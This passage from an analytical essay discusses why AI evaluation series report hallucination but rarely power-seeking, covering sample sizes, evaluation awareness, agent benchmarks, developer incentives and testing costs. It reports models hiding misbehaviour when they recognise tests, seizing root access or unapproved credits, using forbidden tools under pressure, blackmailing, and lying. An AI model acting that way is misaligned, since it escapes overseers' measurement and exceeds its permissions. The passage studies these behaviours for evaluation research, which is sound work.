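Suppose a tester has settled all of this and the model's true rate, r, is 5%. With n independent runs, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n). For a margin of one percentage point:

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

So it takes about 1,800 runs per model to place the rate between 4% and 6%.

Often the behaviour never appears in testing. If its true rate is r, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − r)^n, which stays above 5% as long as r is below roughly 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 at the same 5% threshold takes about 30,000 clean runs, and a model that handled a million jobs a day would still produce 100 cases a day at that rate.

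This makes published rates of zero less convincing. Azarm and colleagues report a power-seeking rate of 0.00% for Grok 4 Fast across 400 tasks, which would rule out rates above 0.75% if the tasks were independent. But the tasks came from only 40 conversations of ten tasks each, and the model could see its earlier work, so its behaviour in one task may have influenced the next. Zero cases in 40 conversations is consistent with power-seeking in up to about 7.5% of conversations.

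The same formula applies to hallucination rates, and a rate near 50% needs about 9,600 runs for a one-point margin of error. But a run in AA-Omniscience is one short question, while a single SysAdmin task can last 25 turns. A one-point error also matters little when the rate is 50%, but at 5% it is a fifth of the rate.

Measuring propensities takes many runs, but a well-funded institute can evidently carry out tests on that scale. In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, an average of about 27,000 per model. They spread these over 11 situations and many combinations of conditions, so each rate rests on far fewer than 27,000 runs.

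### When the model notices the test

More test runs will not correct for evaluation awareness. If a model seeks power in 5% of real jobs, but recognises 60% of test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those, the tester will observe a rate of 0.4 × 5%, or 2%. In general, the observed rate is (1 − a) × r, where r is the rate in real jobs and a is the share of test runs in which the model notices the test and holds back. If a rose from 20% to 60% between editions of a yearly evaluation, the published rate would halve from 4% to 2% with no series break marked, even though the model's propensity had stayed the same.

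The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's rule of thumb for spotting properties with this problem is to ask whether knowing about the test would improve the score. Knowing about the test does not help anyone solve a physics problem, but it may well change how someone behaves in a test of honesty.

The evidence on the size of *a* is patchy. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts two results from 2025. Needham and colleagues showed that leading models can tell test transcripts from ordinary use, and Hua and colleagues reduced test-aware behaviour by altering a model's internal activity. The same paper describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. This is perhaps the best evidence for the measurement view, because the evaluator had tests and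 chose not to publish a verdict from them.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how strong the effect can be in principle. It uses a model built to show a particular marker behaviour when it thinks it is being tested. Telling the model that it was in an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and telling it that it wasn't in one reduced the rate to nearly zero. Telling it that it was "deployed" had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model could still be under evaluation. Because the model was purpose-built, these results can't show how large the effect is in ordinary models.

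Estimates of test awareness in ordinary models vary widely. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) searched 1,680 transcripts and found clear signs of it in only 11, or 0.65%. If those were the only cases, the correction would be trivial, but the search would miss any model that noticed the test without mentioning it. Järviniemi and colleagues found high rates of stated test awareness in the Claude 4.5 models on many of their tests, and had trouble predicting what triggered it. They expected a conflict between the model's goals and those of the humans to look suspicious, but it changed the odds of stated awareness by at most a factor of about two.

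A model's awareness that it is being tested may even raise the measured rate of misbehaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) uses simulated situations to examine how one model behaved in a July 2026 security incident at the UK AISI. A model that thinks a server is fake may break rules because it sees no harm in doing so, and the test will then overstate the danger. Most of the models tested considered, in a majority of runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated. Because the error could go in either direction, a tester cannot simply multiply the observed rate by a correction factor.

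Testers can at least estimate how easily a model can recognise their tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares test transcripts with transcripts of the institute's staff using a coding agent. It measures how often a model mentions a test unprompted and how well it can tell the two kinds of transcript apart when asked. A recurring programme could publish both figures beside its main rate.

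Looking inside the model would help most with detecting unspoken awareness. Voudouris and colleagues argue that measuring a disposition does not require this, since one can find the force that breaks a glass without knowing why glass is brittle. That is true, but a model, unlike a glass, may behave differently when it is being tested. As *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes, researchers have long used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to extract hidden features from it. Changing that activity to control behaviour is harder. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, doing so steered the purpose-built model less well than telling the model whether it was in a test. An evaluator could use probes to look for hidden suspicion, but finding none would not prove that there was none.

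### The tests that exist anyway

Despite these difficulties, researchers keep building tests that others can rerun. MACHIAVELLI (2023) used a fixed set of text games, although choices in a story may be weak evidence of how an agent with real tools would act. Later tests give the model tools and a job.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests models in 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure, in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a model copying itself or gathering resources for itself). The model has a safe tool and a forbidden one and learns that either will finish the job. The safe tool then fails every time. The model receives up to 12 messages, each applying more pressure than the last, and its score is the share of scenarios in which it ever uses the forbidden tool. Without pressure, OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in about 2.2%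 of scenarios. Under full pressure, the average across models was 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%.

Those high figures may overstate the effect of pressure, because a model under full pressure also gets more chances to fail. A model with a 5% chance of using the forbidden tool at each of the 13 levels, regardless of pressure, would score 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. Repetition probably does not explain all the failures, since Sehwag and colleagues report that many came as soon as the pressure began. Wording also affected the scores. When they gave the harmful tools innocent names but kept the warnings, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

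In SysAdmin, Azarm and colleagues put seven models in charge of a Linux machine and gave them ordinary maintenance jobs. Creating a user account, for example, gives the model a chance to grant itself root access. After correction for the judge's false alarms, the models' rates of power-seeking ranged from 0% to 5.56%. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the team ran 40 trials that explicitly told a model to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because of hallucination. It could see the names of later tasks, hallucinated their requirements, and started on them without permission. Azarm and colleagues say its score would have been lower if they had separated hallucination from power-seeking.

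Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used programs rather than model judges for their main scores. After each of their seven tasks, a program checks the files and services to see whether the model took a particular shortcut. In one task, a cloud budget is about to run out, and the model can either follow the official procedure or take credits from another team without approval. When the official procedure could not cover the shortfall, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits and said finance would reconcile them later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

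They ran each task in eight variants, which is close to what Voudouris and colleagues ask for. Blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Describing the task as critical made no difference. Shortcuts occurred in 5.1% of runs overall, but not all of them were misbehaviour, because two of the eight variants permitted the shortcut. The published differences between variants imply that these two variants accounted for 18 of the 86 shortcuts.

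Järviniemi and colleagues went further and abandoned absolute rates. Their first versions typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they had to modify the situations until some appeared. The raw rate from such a test mostly reflects how hard the testers tried to produce misbehaviour. They therefore varied 12 features independently and estimated how much each one changed the odds of misbehaviour. They also tried out their modifications on randomly chosen conditions and models. If they had tuned a situation to produce misbehaviour under threat, it would naturally have produced less without the threat, and they might have mistaken the difference for self-preservation. Of the significant effects from a stated goal or a goal conflict, 92% were increases in misbehaviour, as expected.

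Automated audits take less work than hand-built tests, because one language model plays out a situation for another and a judge scores the transcript. Järviniemi and colleagues expect such simulations to have less structure and possibly lower quality than hand-built tests. Petri, the tool used in the Mythos 5 investigation, is one example, and *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports Petri scores on a scale from 1 to 10. An average score is not a propensity, because a mean of 2 could come from a model that scores 2 every time or from one that scores 1 in eight runs and 10 in the ninth, and the second model is far more worrying.

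### How far the tests agree

| Test | What counts as a case | What decides it | Runs per model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropensityBench (Sehwag and colleagues) | Any use of a forbidden tool | Record of tool calls | 5,874 tasks | 46.9% on average under full pressure |
| SysAdmin (Azarm and colleagues) | Seeking power beyond the task's needs | Model judge, with human checks | 400 | 0% to 5.56% |
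| Instrumental Choices (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) | Taking a specified shortcut | State of files and services | 168 | 0% to 17.3% |
| Propensity Inference (Järviniemi and colleagues) | A specified unsanctioned act | Model judges | About 27,000 on average | Changes in odds |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on one power-seeking test and 5.56% on another, so neither number can be the model's overall power-seeking rate.

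The results agree more on which models and situations are worse. Google's Gemini models had the highest rates in PropensityBench, SysAdmin and Instrumental Choices, although the versions tested differed and hallucination inflated one result. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 1.03% in SysAdmin and no cases in 168 runs of Instrumental Choices. Those two results are compatible, because a model with a true rate of 1.03% would have about an 18% chance of producing no cases in 168 independent runs.

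The tests seem to conflict over pressure, which greatly raised the rate in PropensityBench but not in SysAdmin or Instrumental Choices. In SysAdmin, the judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks without a threat of termination and 7 of 700 with one, a difference that could easily be chance. But the safe tool in PropensityBench never works, and a blocked route also had the largest effect in Instrumental Choices. So pressure may have little effect on a model that still has an honest way to finish the task, and much more on one that doesn't. Nobody has yet tested this by varying pressure and the availability of an honest route together across all three designs, but it is the kind of hypothesis about π that Voudouris and colleagues want.

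### Hallucination figures are imperfect too

Recurring programmes publish hallucination rates even though these have serious problems of validity. The two main scales differ by a factor of ten or more, each measures one point on a curve, and a rate can change because the questions or the denominator changed. Such faults therefore cannot by themselves explain why yearly reports leave out power-seeking.

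A defender of this view can answer that the faults are more serious in measurements of propensities than in tests of factual accuracy. Two people who check a summary against its article will usually agree, errors are common enough to count, and a model has less opportunity to hide them. A model could still be more careful about facts when it suspects a test, but that would not help it answer a question whose answer it does not know. An error in a power-seeking rate may also do more damage, because someone might give a dangerous model more access after seeing a falsely low rate.

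This view is strongest for rare behaviour by models that may recognise the test. No existing instrument could support a yearly statement that a model seeks power in fewer than 1 in 10,000 jobs. The view is much weaker for behaviour that appears in several percent of runs and changes with the situation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues have shown that testers can score such behaviour without a judge, and they conclude that robust measurement of these tendencies is already feasible. Their 168 runs per model are too few for a precise rate, but more runs would fix that.

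None of the four tests in the table existed when the 2025 edition of the AI Index came out, so the lack of a suitable test is a reasonable explanation for why it omitted agents that seek power. That explanation will be less convincing for later editions. Stanford HAI already prints two hallucination scales side by side and warns readers not to compare them directly, and it could print the results of SysAdmin and Instrumental Choices with the same warning.

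## The view that incentives favour the easy measures

By 2026 several teams had built power-seeking tests that others could rerun, but none of the three public series had adopted one. Perhaps nobody gained enough from adopting one. A good test can go unused if the people who would have to fund it, run it or submit their models to it benefit more from an easier one.

In 1991, economists worked out how incentives can favour the easy measures, while trying to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could pay by results.

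### Two tasks and one set of rewards

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employee with several duties, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test results, but the same reasoning can apply to an AI developer.

Suppose the developer divides its staff's hours between reducing hallucination (t₁) and reducing power-seeking (t₂). Outsiders cannot see the hours. They see a score for each task, which equals the effort plus a random error. The two errors are independent, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². Outsiders reward the developer as follows:

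reward = β + α₁ × (first score) + α₂ × (second score)

Here β is a fixed payment, and α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for each extra point.

An hour of work is equally burdensome to the developer on either task, so the developer spends each hour on the task with the higher reward. If α₁ is even slightly higher than α₂, all the effort made for the reward goes into work on hallucination and none into work on power-seeking. Anyone who wants some effort on both tasks has to reward them at the same rate.

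But rewarding a noisy score makes the developer's income depend partly on luck. A developer who dislikes risk will want compensation for that, and the amount is:

risk cost = ½ × r × (α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

where r is the developer's risk aversion. Take r = 1, a variance of 1 for the hallucination score and 25 for the power-seeking score, and a reward rate of 0.5:

- Rewarding hallucination alone costs ½ × 0.5² × 1 = **0.125**.
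- Rewarding both costs ½ × (0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 25) = **3.25**.

Paying for both costs 26 times as much, but the developer doesn't work more hours in total, because the highest hourly pay is 0.5 either way. Paying for both is therefore worthwhile only if moving some hours to power-seeking creates more than 3.125 in extra value.

Outsiders could also pay a fixed sum that doesn't depend on either score. People do some work even when they aren't paid by results, and they will then divide their effort between the tasks as asked. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed payment is best when the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task.

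Averaging 25 independent runs of the power-seeking test would reduce its error variance from 25 to 1, and the cost of rewarding both tasks from 3.25 to 0.25. But a noisy test makes a property expensive to reward, and as long as the property goes unrewarded, nobody has much reason to pay for the extra runs. Averaging removes only random error, so it can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

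### How well this describes AI developers

Developers have limited staff and computing time, and outsiders judge them partly by published scores. The argument doesn't require developers to be dishonest or risk-averse. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that similar results follow without risk aversion if the agent, here the developer, can waste effort on manipulating the measure.

Other parts of the model fit less well. A developer has no single employer who writes its contract. Its rewards come from customers, investors and governments, none of whom could switch to a fixed wage on behalf of the others. Developers also choose many of the tests and decide which results to publish, whereas the employee in the model has no say over how the employer measures the work. So the model explains why a developer might neglect power-seeking better than it explains why nobody publishes a figure for it. Explaining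 the missing figure requires adding that evaluators also respond to rewards, such as citations, grants or customers.

The most important assumption is that the two tasks compete. In the more general version of the model, where the second task can't be measured at all, the best reward rate for the first is proportional to:

B₁ − B₂ × (hours of task 2 displaced by each extra hour on task 1)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour of work on hallucination and on power-seeking, respectively. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2, and each hour on hallucination displaces 0.75 hours on power-seeking, the net value of an extra hour on hallucination is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and outsiders would do better to discourage work on hallucination, the measurable task. But if progress on one task makes the other easier, the displacement is negative and rewarding the first helps both. The SysAdmin results show some sign of this,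 since Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucinations raised its power-seeking rate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that employers should put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and reward results more strongly in the first. For a developer, that might mean a separate team for propensity evaluations, with a budget that does not depend on its scores.

### Scores that rise with every new model

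Developers have a particular reason to like a safety test if scores on it rise whenever models become more capable, because they can then report progress on safety without doing any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives that name to presenting capability gains as safety gains, and checks which benchmarks make it possible.

The researchers took 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, they compared the models' ranking by safety with their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Pairs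 of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to distinguish from a capability benchmark.

| Benchmark | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, facts supplied | Answering from the facts despite a stereotype | 0.77 |
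| BBQ, facts missing | Not guessing from a stereotype | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI, power score | Not seeking power in text games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

In 2024, a developer who reported ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores with every release could expect to show improvement, while one who reported sycophancy could expect to show it getting worse. More capable models also tended to seek more power in the MACHIAVELLI games, although the scores differed little from model to model.

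Even the choice of formula can matter, as it does for calibration, which HELM dropped. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between calibration and accuracy when they measured calibration with the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between a model's stated probabilities and the outcomes. The correlation was 0.20 when they compared the model's confidence only with how often it was right at that level of confidence.

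None of this proves that anyone chose a test because it would make them look good. TruthfulQA was free and well known, which is reason enough to run it. But Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting, as a safety metric, results on the BBQ questions that supply the facts needed to answer. BBQ's designers had included those questions for comparison with the ambiguous ones.

The pattern has held up in newer models. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight of the benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others with the same label. The findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

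Desai and colleagues also looked more closely at BBQ, a bias benchmark. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. On average, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15. The researchers add that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. However, they tested only single-turn tasks, so they did not cover the long tasks that give an agent a chance to seek power.

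Honesty evaluations are the clearest case of an easy measure standing in for a hard one. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put a model in a situation where lying about a fact would be useful, such as writing a press statement, then ask it about the same fact neutrally. They count a lie if the model's statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answers. Among 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A developer who uses a test of factual knowledge as an honesty test will therefore tend to report improvement while lying gets no rarer. According to Ren and colleagues, Anthropic made this substitution in 2023, when it defined its honesty evaluations as checks for accurate and factual information.

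The pattern is weaker for agents. Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safe behaviour in PropensityBench. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios where a model can blackmail someone or leak information. Their capability score correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when they expanded the comparison from 21 models to 40, so the evidence that capable agents behave worse is weak. But developers evidently can't count on the next model to improve these scores.

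Companies can still deliberately improve how their models behave. In Wang and colleagues' scenarios, Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation. A company whose models behave well has good reason to advertise that, and a public ranking would give the others a reason to catch up. Anyone who holds the incentive view therefore has to explain why the companies with good results have not asked for one.

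### Behaviour that customers don't pay for

One answer is that propensities such as power-seeking affect revenue only indirectly. A coding benchmark helps a developer build and sell a better coding model, so developers will produce such tests even without outside funding. A test of sycophancy may work against the developer, because flattery could keep users coming back. Power-seeking matters mainly because it could lead to a disaster that may never happen and would mostly harm other people. A developer guided only by profit would therefore measure it less than the public would want, which makes it a natural subject for outside researchers.

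Interviews with developers fit this account. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025). One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that business customers focus more on toxic output than on bias and unequal performance, because toxic output could damage their reputations. Sensitive content, which includes hate speech and violence, was also the best-reported of the seven social impacts the paper examined.

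Those are developers' accounts of what customers want. MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, asked more directly what buyers need at a 2025 summit on AI agents. It asked participants which evaluations they would need if they were deciding whether to launch an agent in 2026 that could place an order or issue a refund. The resulting plan has four categories: correctness, safety, security and control.

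Accuracy is only one of the four, which suggests that businesses care about other things too. "Control" could even include whether an agent exceeds its permissions. But the plan covers agents with a limited range of actions in structured settings, so it may miss power-seeking that appears only when an agent has a long task and many ways to do it. The 34 organisations at the summit included AI laboratories, safety institutes, startups and large software companies, so their answer is a poor substitute for a survey of customers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are helping to write the standard that customers may use to judge these companies' products.

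Customers could come to care about power-seeking as AI agents take on more work. A shop has little reason to worry about a chatbot's desire for power, but it has a direct interest in whether a refund agent will give itself access to the company's bank account. If incentives are what keep power-seeking out of recurring public evaluations, the first regular figures on it should come from tests that businesses use to choose agents.

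### What changed when two government institutes changed their names

Governments could pay for the measurements that the market neglects. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and renamed them in 2025.

eWeek reports that the British institute began with the aim to "explore all the risks". As Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, recalls, these included chemical and biological weapons and the possibility that humanity might lose control of a superintelligent system. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, a change that DSIT (2025), the department responsible, called a "reset". In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), said the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications. He listed the development of chemical and biological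 weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to eWeek, the official announcement also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The government seems to have remained interested in what models do on their own initiative, even though every example in Kyle's list involves a person misusing AI. On the day he sent the letter, ministers told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and called the institute critical to dealing with these risks (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute has since published propensity research, including the 2026 study of 23 models by Järviniemi and colleagues.

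The American change came on 3 June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center remained part of NIST, which describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing (NIST, 2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that its new focus is "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In the passage CIO Dive quotes, Lutnick said the change would help the department evaluate AI systems' capabilities and find their vulnerabilities. He also complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security".

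The word "demonstrable" in the American mandate favours dangers that a tester can show on request. A tester can demonstrate that a model knows how to attack a network, but showing that it would seek power in ordinary use is harder, for the reasons in the last section. An official who had to choose between the two under that mandate would probably fund the test for network attacks.

The British change does not fit the idea that incentives favour easy measures. The government explicitly ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, even though multiple-choice tests for bias had existed for years and were easy to run. It kept loss of control on the agenda, which is much harder to measure than bias. Political incentives seem to have mattered more than ease. One developer whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed likewise said the company played down bias because of the political climate.

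### Telling incentives from difficulty

Companies sometimes publish results that make them look bad. In the best-known example, which Ren and colleagues recount in the MASK paper, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 describes the model pretending to be visually impaired so that a human worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. The blackmail scenarios that Wang and colleagues reused came partly from researchers at Anthropic, who had no obvious commercial reason to invent them.

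These examples rule out the crudest version of the incentive view, in which companies suppress anything embarrassing. They are weaker evidence against a milder version, in which companies prefer one-off disclosures to regular measurements. A striking story about one model can make its developer look candid without obliging it to publish anything next time, whereas a rate published with every release would let customers see if it rose.

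Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, who gave reasons both for and against this view. One thought that companies often publicised safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign, and noted that a bad score had no clear consequences. The interviewees in industry based their own safety decisions on red-teaming, user logs and feedback, not on published benchmarks. But another interviewee, who worked on mental health, described repeated rounds of training and discussion to get clinical experts to agree on what counted as harm. Better incentives would not have made the experts agree. The five interviews show that both problems exist, but not how common either is.

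The best way to separate the two causes is to find a property that is easy to measure but unwelcome to report. Reuel and colleagues found one in environmental costs. They scored 186 developers' release reports from 0 (nothing) to 3 (full detail) on each of seven social impacts. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The quarterly samples are small, but reporting also declined across successive releases from the same company.

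Developers still knew which hardware they used and how long they ran it, so difficulty cannot explain most of that fall. One interviewee said that the environment had become a touchy subject, and that companies reported nothing because they did not want to look bad. Reuel and colleagues put privacy and the working conditions of data labellers in a different category, where reliable methods are lacking. That seems right for privacy but doubtful for labellers, since a company can at least count the labellers it pays.

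Another approach is to compare people who face the same difficulty but have different incentives. Evaluations by outsiders scored 2.64 for detail on average, against 0.77 for developers' own. This suggests that developers could do better if they wanted to, but the true gap is probably smaller. Reuel and colleagues found many of the outside evaluations by searching for work on these subjects, and a paper about bias will tend to describe its bias test more fully than a general report on a new model.

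They did not examine power-seeking, but similar comparisons are possible, and sycophancy would be a good place to start. Counting how often a model gives in to a mistaken user is not much harder than counting unsupported claims in summaries, and the result may be as embarrassing as a power-seeking rate. If difficulty were the main obstacle, sycophancy rates should appear in regular reports about as often as hallucination rates. The main safety scores in the 2026 AI Index include two hallucination leaderboards but no sycophancy rate. This is only weak evidence for the role of incentives, because Stanford HAI, which publishes the Index, sells no models and depends on what others have measured.

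For power-seeking, one test is to compare the rates outsiders have measured with which developers publish comparable figures. If only developers with low rates publish, incentives are the likelier cause. If nobody publishes, including companies whose rates are low, difficulty or cost becomes more plausible. A legal requirement would be a stronger test. If regulators demanded a power-seeking rate and companies produced figures within months that outsiders could reproduce, the methods must already have been feasible.

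## The view that upkeep wears out costly measures

Even if a regulator demanded a power-seeking rate and companies produced one that outsiders could reproduce, somebody would have to produce it again the next year, on new models, with whatever staff and money remained. So a measure can disappear even when it is feasible and everybody wants it, because it could fail in any new edition.

For every edition, a measure has to be affordable, comparable with the last edition, runnable on every model in the table, and defensible when a company with a bad score complains. If a long agent test has a 7% chance of failing each requirement, independently of the others, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%. For a question set with a 1.3% chance of failing each requirement, that chance is only about 5%.

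### Ten measures after five editions

Take a programme with ten measures, five cheap and five costly, and use those two invented rates. In each new edition, a cheap measure has a 5% chance of being dropped and a costly one 25%. After five editions, the expected numbers left are:

- cheap: 5 × 0.95⁵ ≈ **3.9**
- costly: 5 × 0.75⁵ ≈ **1.2**

The share of costly measures has fallen from 50% to about 23%, though nobody set out to reduce it. The editors made a handful of separate decisions, each of which may have been sensible.

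Adding cheap and costly measures in equal numbers doesn't restore the balance. If the editors add one of each in every edition, the totals settle where additions match losses, at 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 cheap measures and 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 costly ones, so 17% of the measures are costly. To keep an even split, the editors would have to add five costly measures for every cheap one.

### What one evaluation costs

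Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the cost of putting one model or agent through various tests:

| Test | What the system does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | Answers questions in 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 in fees |
| TAU-bench Airline | Serves airline customers | $0.31 to $180 |
| GAIA | Acts as a web assistant | $7.80 to $2,829 |
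| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 data-science competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

Question sets were not always cheap, as HELM's upper figure shows. But researchers later found they could cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get nearly the same ranking of models. Another team cut MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

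Agent tests are much harder to shrink. One method keeps only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time, which reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. It would work poorly for a power-seeking test, because it would discard a situation in which models misbehave 5% of the time. *EarlyEval* (2026) saves money by predicting whether an agent will succeed and stopping the run early. This also suits tests of capabilities better than tests of propensities, since an agent stopped at step 20 can't take the extra access it would have taken at step 40.

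Evaluators also can't save money by testing only cheap models, because readers want figures for the newest ones. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of $163 for one run of the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project. The cost per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1.

These prices mostly cover running each evaluation once. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) puts the cost of HAL's 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, at about $40,000. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would cost $320,000. Repetition matters because an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on a single run may succeed consistently across eight runs only 25% of the time. Limiting the computing allowed in each run would reduce the cost, but results AISI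 published in March 2026 suggest that tests with modest limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks.

Many groups couldn't afford PaperBench, so OpenAI built a weaker version that grades an agent's code without running it. This version costs about $4,200 instead of $9,500, but it doesn't check whether the code reproduces the paper's results. The full test still exists, but a group with $5,000 to spend will presumably report results from the cheaper one. Reiter, in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, similarly describes researchers who test coding with the simpler HumanEval because SWE-bench is complex and expensive to run.

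### Running the same test on every new model

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has kept a labour-intensive series going since March 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task that METR expects an agent to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Evaluating one model takes about 1,000 runs. These could in theory finish in a day, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people check runs for cheating, so the process takes at least one to two weeks. METR says limited capacity may force it to skip some releases. In May 2026 it still had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. These gaps would have given an editor who wanted to compare the leading companies good reason to leave the indicator out.

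Evaluators cannot run some tests on certain models, however much they spend. METR keeps its tasks private, so it needs a provider that retains no data. HELM dropped calibration partly because developers stopped giving outsiders the probabilities that models assign to their outputs. A probe for hidden suspicion requires access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders generally lack for closed models. A programme that insists on the same tests for every model must therefore drop either the probe or the models whose internal activity it cannot access.

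Even a test that is run on every model saturates over time. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, and in 42.9% of the benchmarks less than two years old. Replacing a saturated test breaks the series of scores unless the evaluator runs the older models on the new test. Running ten models would cost at most $1,800 on TAU-bench Airline but about $95,000 on PaperBench. Sometimes a model can't be rerun because it is unavailable, as the leading model, Claude Fable 5, was when Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index in June.

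METR has already had to enlarge its task set once, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) calls the larger set nearly saturated too. Harder tasks are longer, and METR has to pay skilled people to complete them to find out how long they take. The LessWrong discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that the series in its original form may eventually not be worth maintaining, and suggests that AI judges could estimate task length instead.

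Upkeep also affected what METR tested in the first place. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR acknowledging that it uses only tasks a program can score, which makes them less open-ended. Few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make the human comparisons more expensive.

### When the people move on

Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* carries a notice that the team has paused adding new models to focus on measuring reliability. The project runs on grants from two philanthropic funders and three Princeton initiatives, plus free model access from OpenAI and Google. None of these is a permanent budget for annual updates, and a research team has little reason to keep rerunning a finished study when it could start a new one.

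HAL's pause fits the upkeep view only partly. The team stopped updating ordinary success rates to study consistency, robustness and safety, which are harder to measure. HELM's closure affected all its measures, not just the costly ones. Staff and grant turnover therefore better explains why evaluation series stop than why the surviving ones shift towards easy measures.

### Porter on rule-bound numbers

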